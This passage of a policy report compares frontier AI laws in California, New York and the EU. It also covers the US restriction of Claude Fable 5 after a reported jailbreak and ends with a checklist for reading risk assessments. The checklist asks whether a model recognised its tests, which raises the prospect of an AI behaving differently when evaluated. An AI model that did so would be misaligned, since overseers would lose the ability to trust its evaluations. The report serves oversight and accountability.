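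| New York: RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| EU: AI Act, supported by the Code of Practice | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, after the Commission finds a serious risk |

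SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

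Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them a way to do so anonymously.

California mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedure and describes it honestly. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply fully, and a more ambitious framework would give it more commitments it could violate. The penalty is also small for a large developer. A $1 million fine would be less than 18 minutes of revenue for a company earning $30 billion a year, although a serious case could involve several violations.

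New York's law is similar to California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have made New York's law much stronger than California's, but the governor and legislature removed it in later amendments. The Future of Life Institute lists a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, among those in force or due to take effect.

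The EU has gone furthest in regulation. Its AI Act imposes binding duties, and signing the voluntary Code of Practice gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must address the risks, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and reassess them before proceeding.

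The company makes that decision itself, using criteria it has set in advance, and must justify it in a report to the AI Office. The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. A 3% fine would cost the same $30 billion company $900 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

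Of the three rules, only the EU's directly concerns whether the company's conclusion is right. But the Commission had held its enforcement powers for barely a month when OpenAI released Astra, and regulators will need people who can dispute a developer's evidence within days. Without them, the Commission is more likely to act after a release than before it.

### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework to these legal duties. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

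Separate documents are easier to keep accurate, because legal terms differ from the ones engineers use. But the separation could limit what a regulator can enforce. If OpenAI designates the governance framework for SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not violate the duty to follow a published framework. OpenAI could still be liable for a misleading public statement about its risks.

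### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped the use of a released model without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying it had no other practical way to comply.

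The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, and the department has often used this power to restrict sales of chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) wrote that the letter to Anthropic relied on rules about military and intelligence users. Those rules are tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, so using them to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide was unprecedented.

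Anthropic called the reported jailbreak that prompted the order a narrow problem and said other models had similar weaknesses. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

The restriction lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates its end to June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department had evaluated the risks the models "now presented" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The Future of Life Institute noted that similar restrictions later applied to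 OpenAI's Sol model.

The government may well have been right to worry about the jailbreak. But it had no published standard for how well a model should resist jailbreaks, so other developers could not tell from the case what would be acceptable. Export law is also poorly suited to dangers that do not involve foreigners, such as an accident during training.

A week before the Fable 5 release, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety reported that the order divided testing among several national security agencies. Days later, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations. These changes may give the government more information about new models but leave outsiders with less.

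### What Congress might add

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require independent audits of frontier developers. It would also override local laws on AI development, but not laws on its deployment. Audits would help outsiders judge a company's procedure, but would not by themselves let anyone stop a release. More recent proposals would let the government block dangerous models.

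Amodei has also called for measures including mandatory testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz agreed with him that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. People who suffer harm can sue without waiting for a regulator, but lawsuits are a poor substitute for a power to block a release because a court can award compensation only after the damage is done.

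### A checklist for reading an assessment

Someone reading a system card or Risk Report can learn a lot from a few questions:

1. Which models does it cover, and on what date? Does it include models that only staff can use?
2. Did the company set its thresholds before it saw the results, and has it changed them since?
3. When a model failed a test, how many attempts did it get, and how hard did the testers try to bring out its ability?
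4. Did anyone attack all the safeguards together, and is there evidence that they were actually running?
5. Would the argument still work if the model had recognised the tests?
6. Does the case for going ahead depend on what rivals are doing?
7. Who made the decision, and did the company publish what its advisers recommended?
8. Could the company edit, redact or veto the outside review? Did the reviewer agree with the reasoning, or only with the conclusion?
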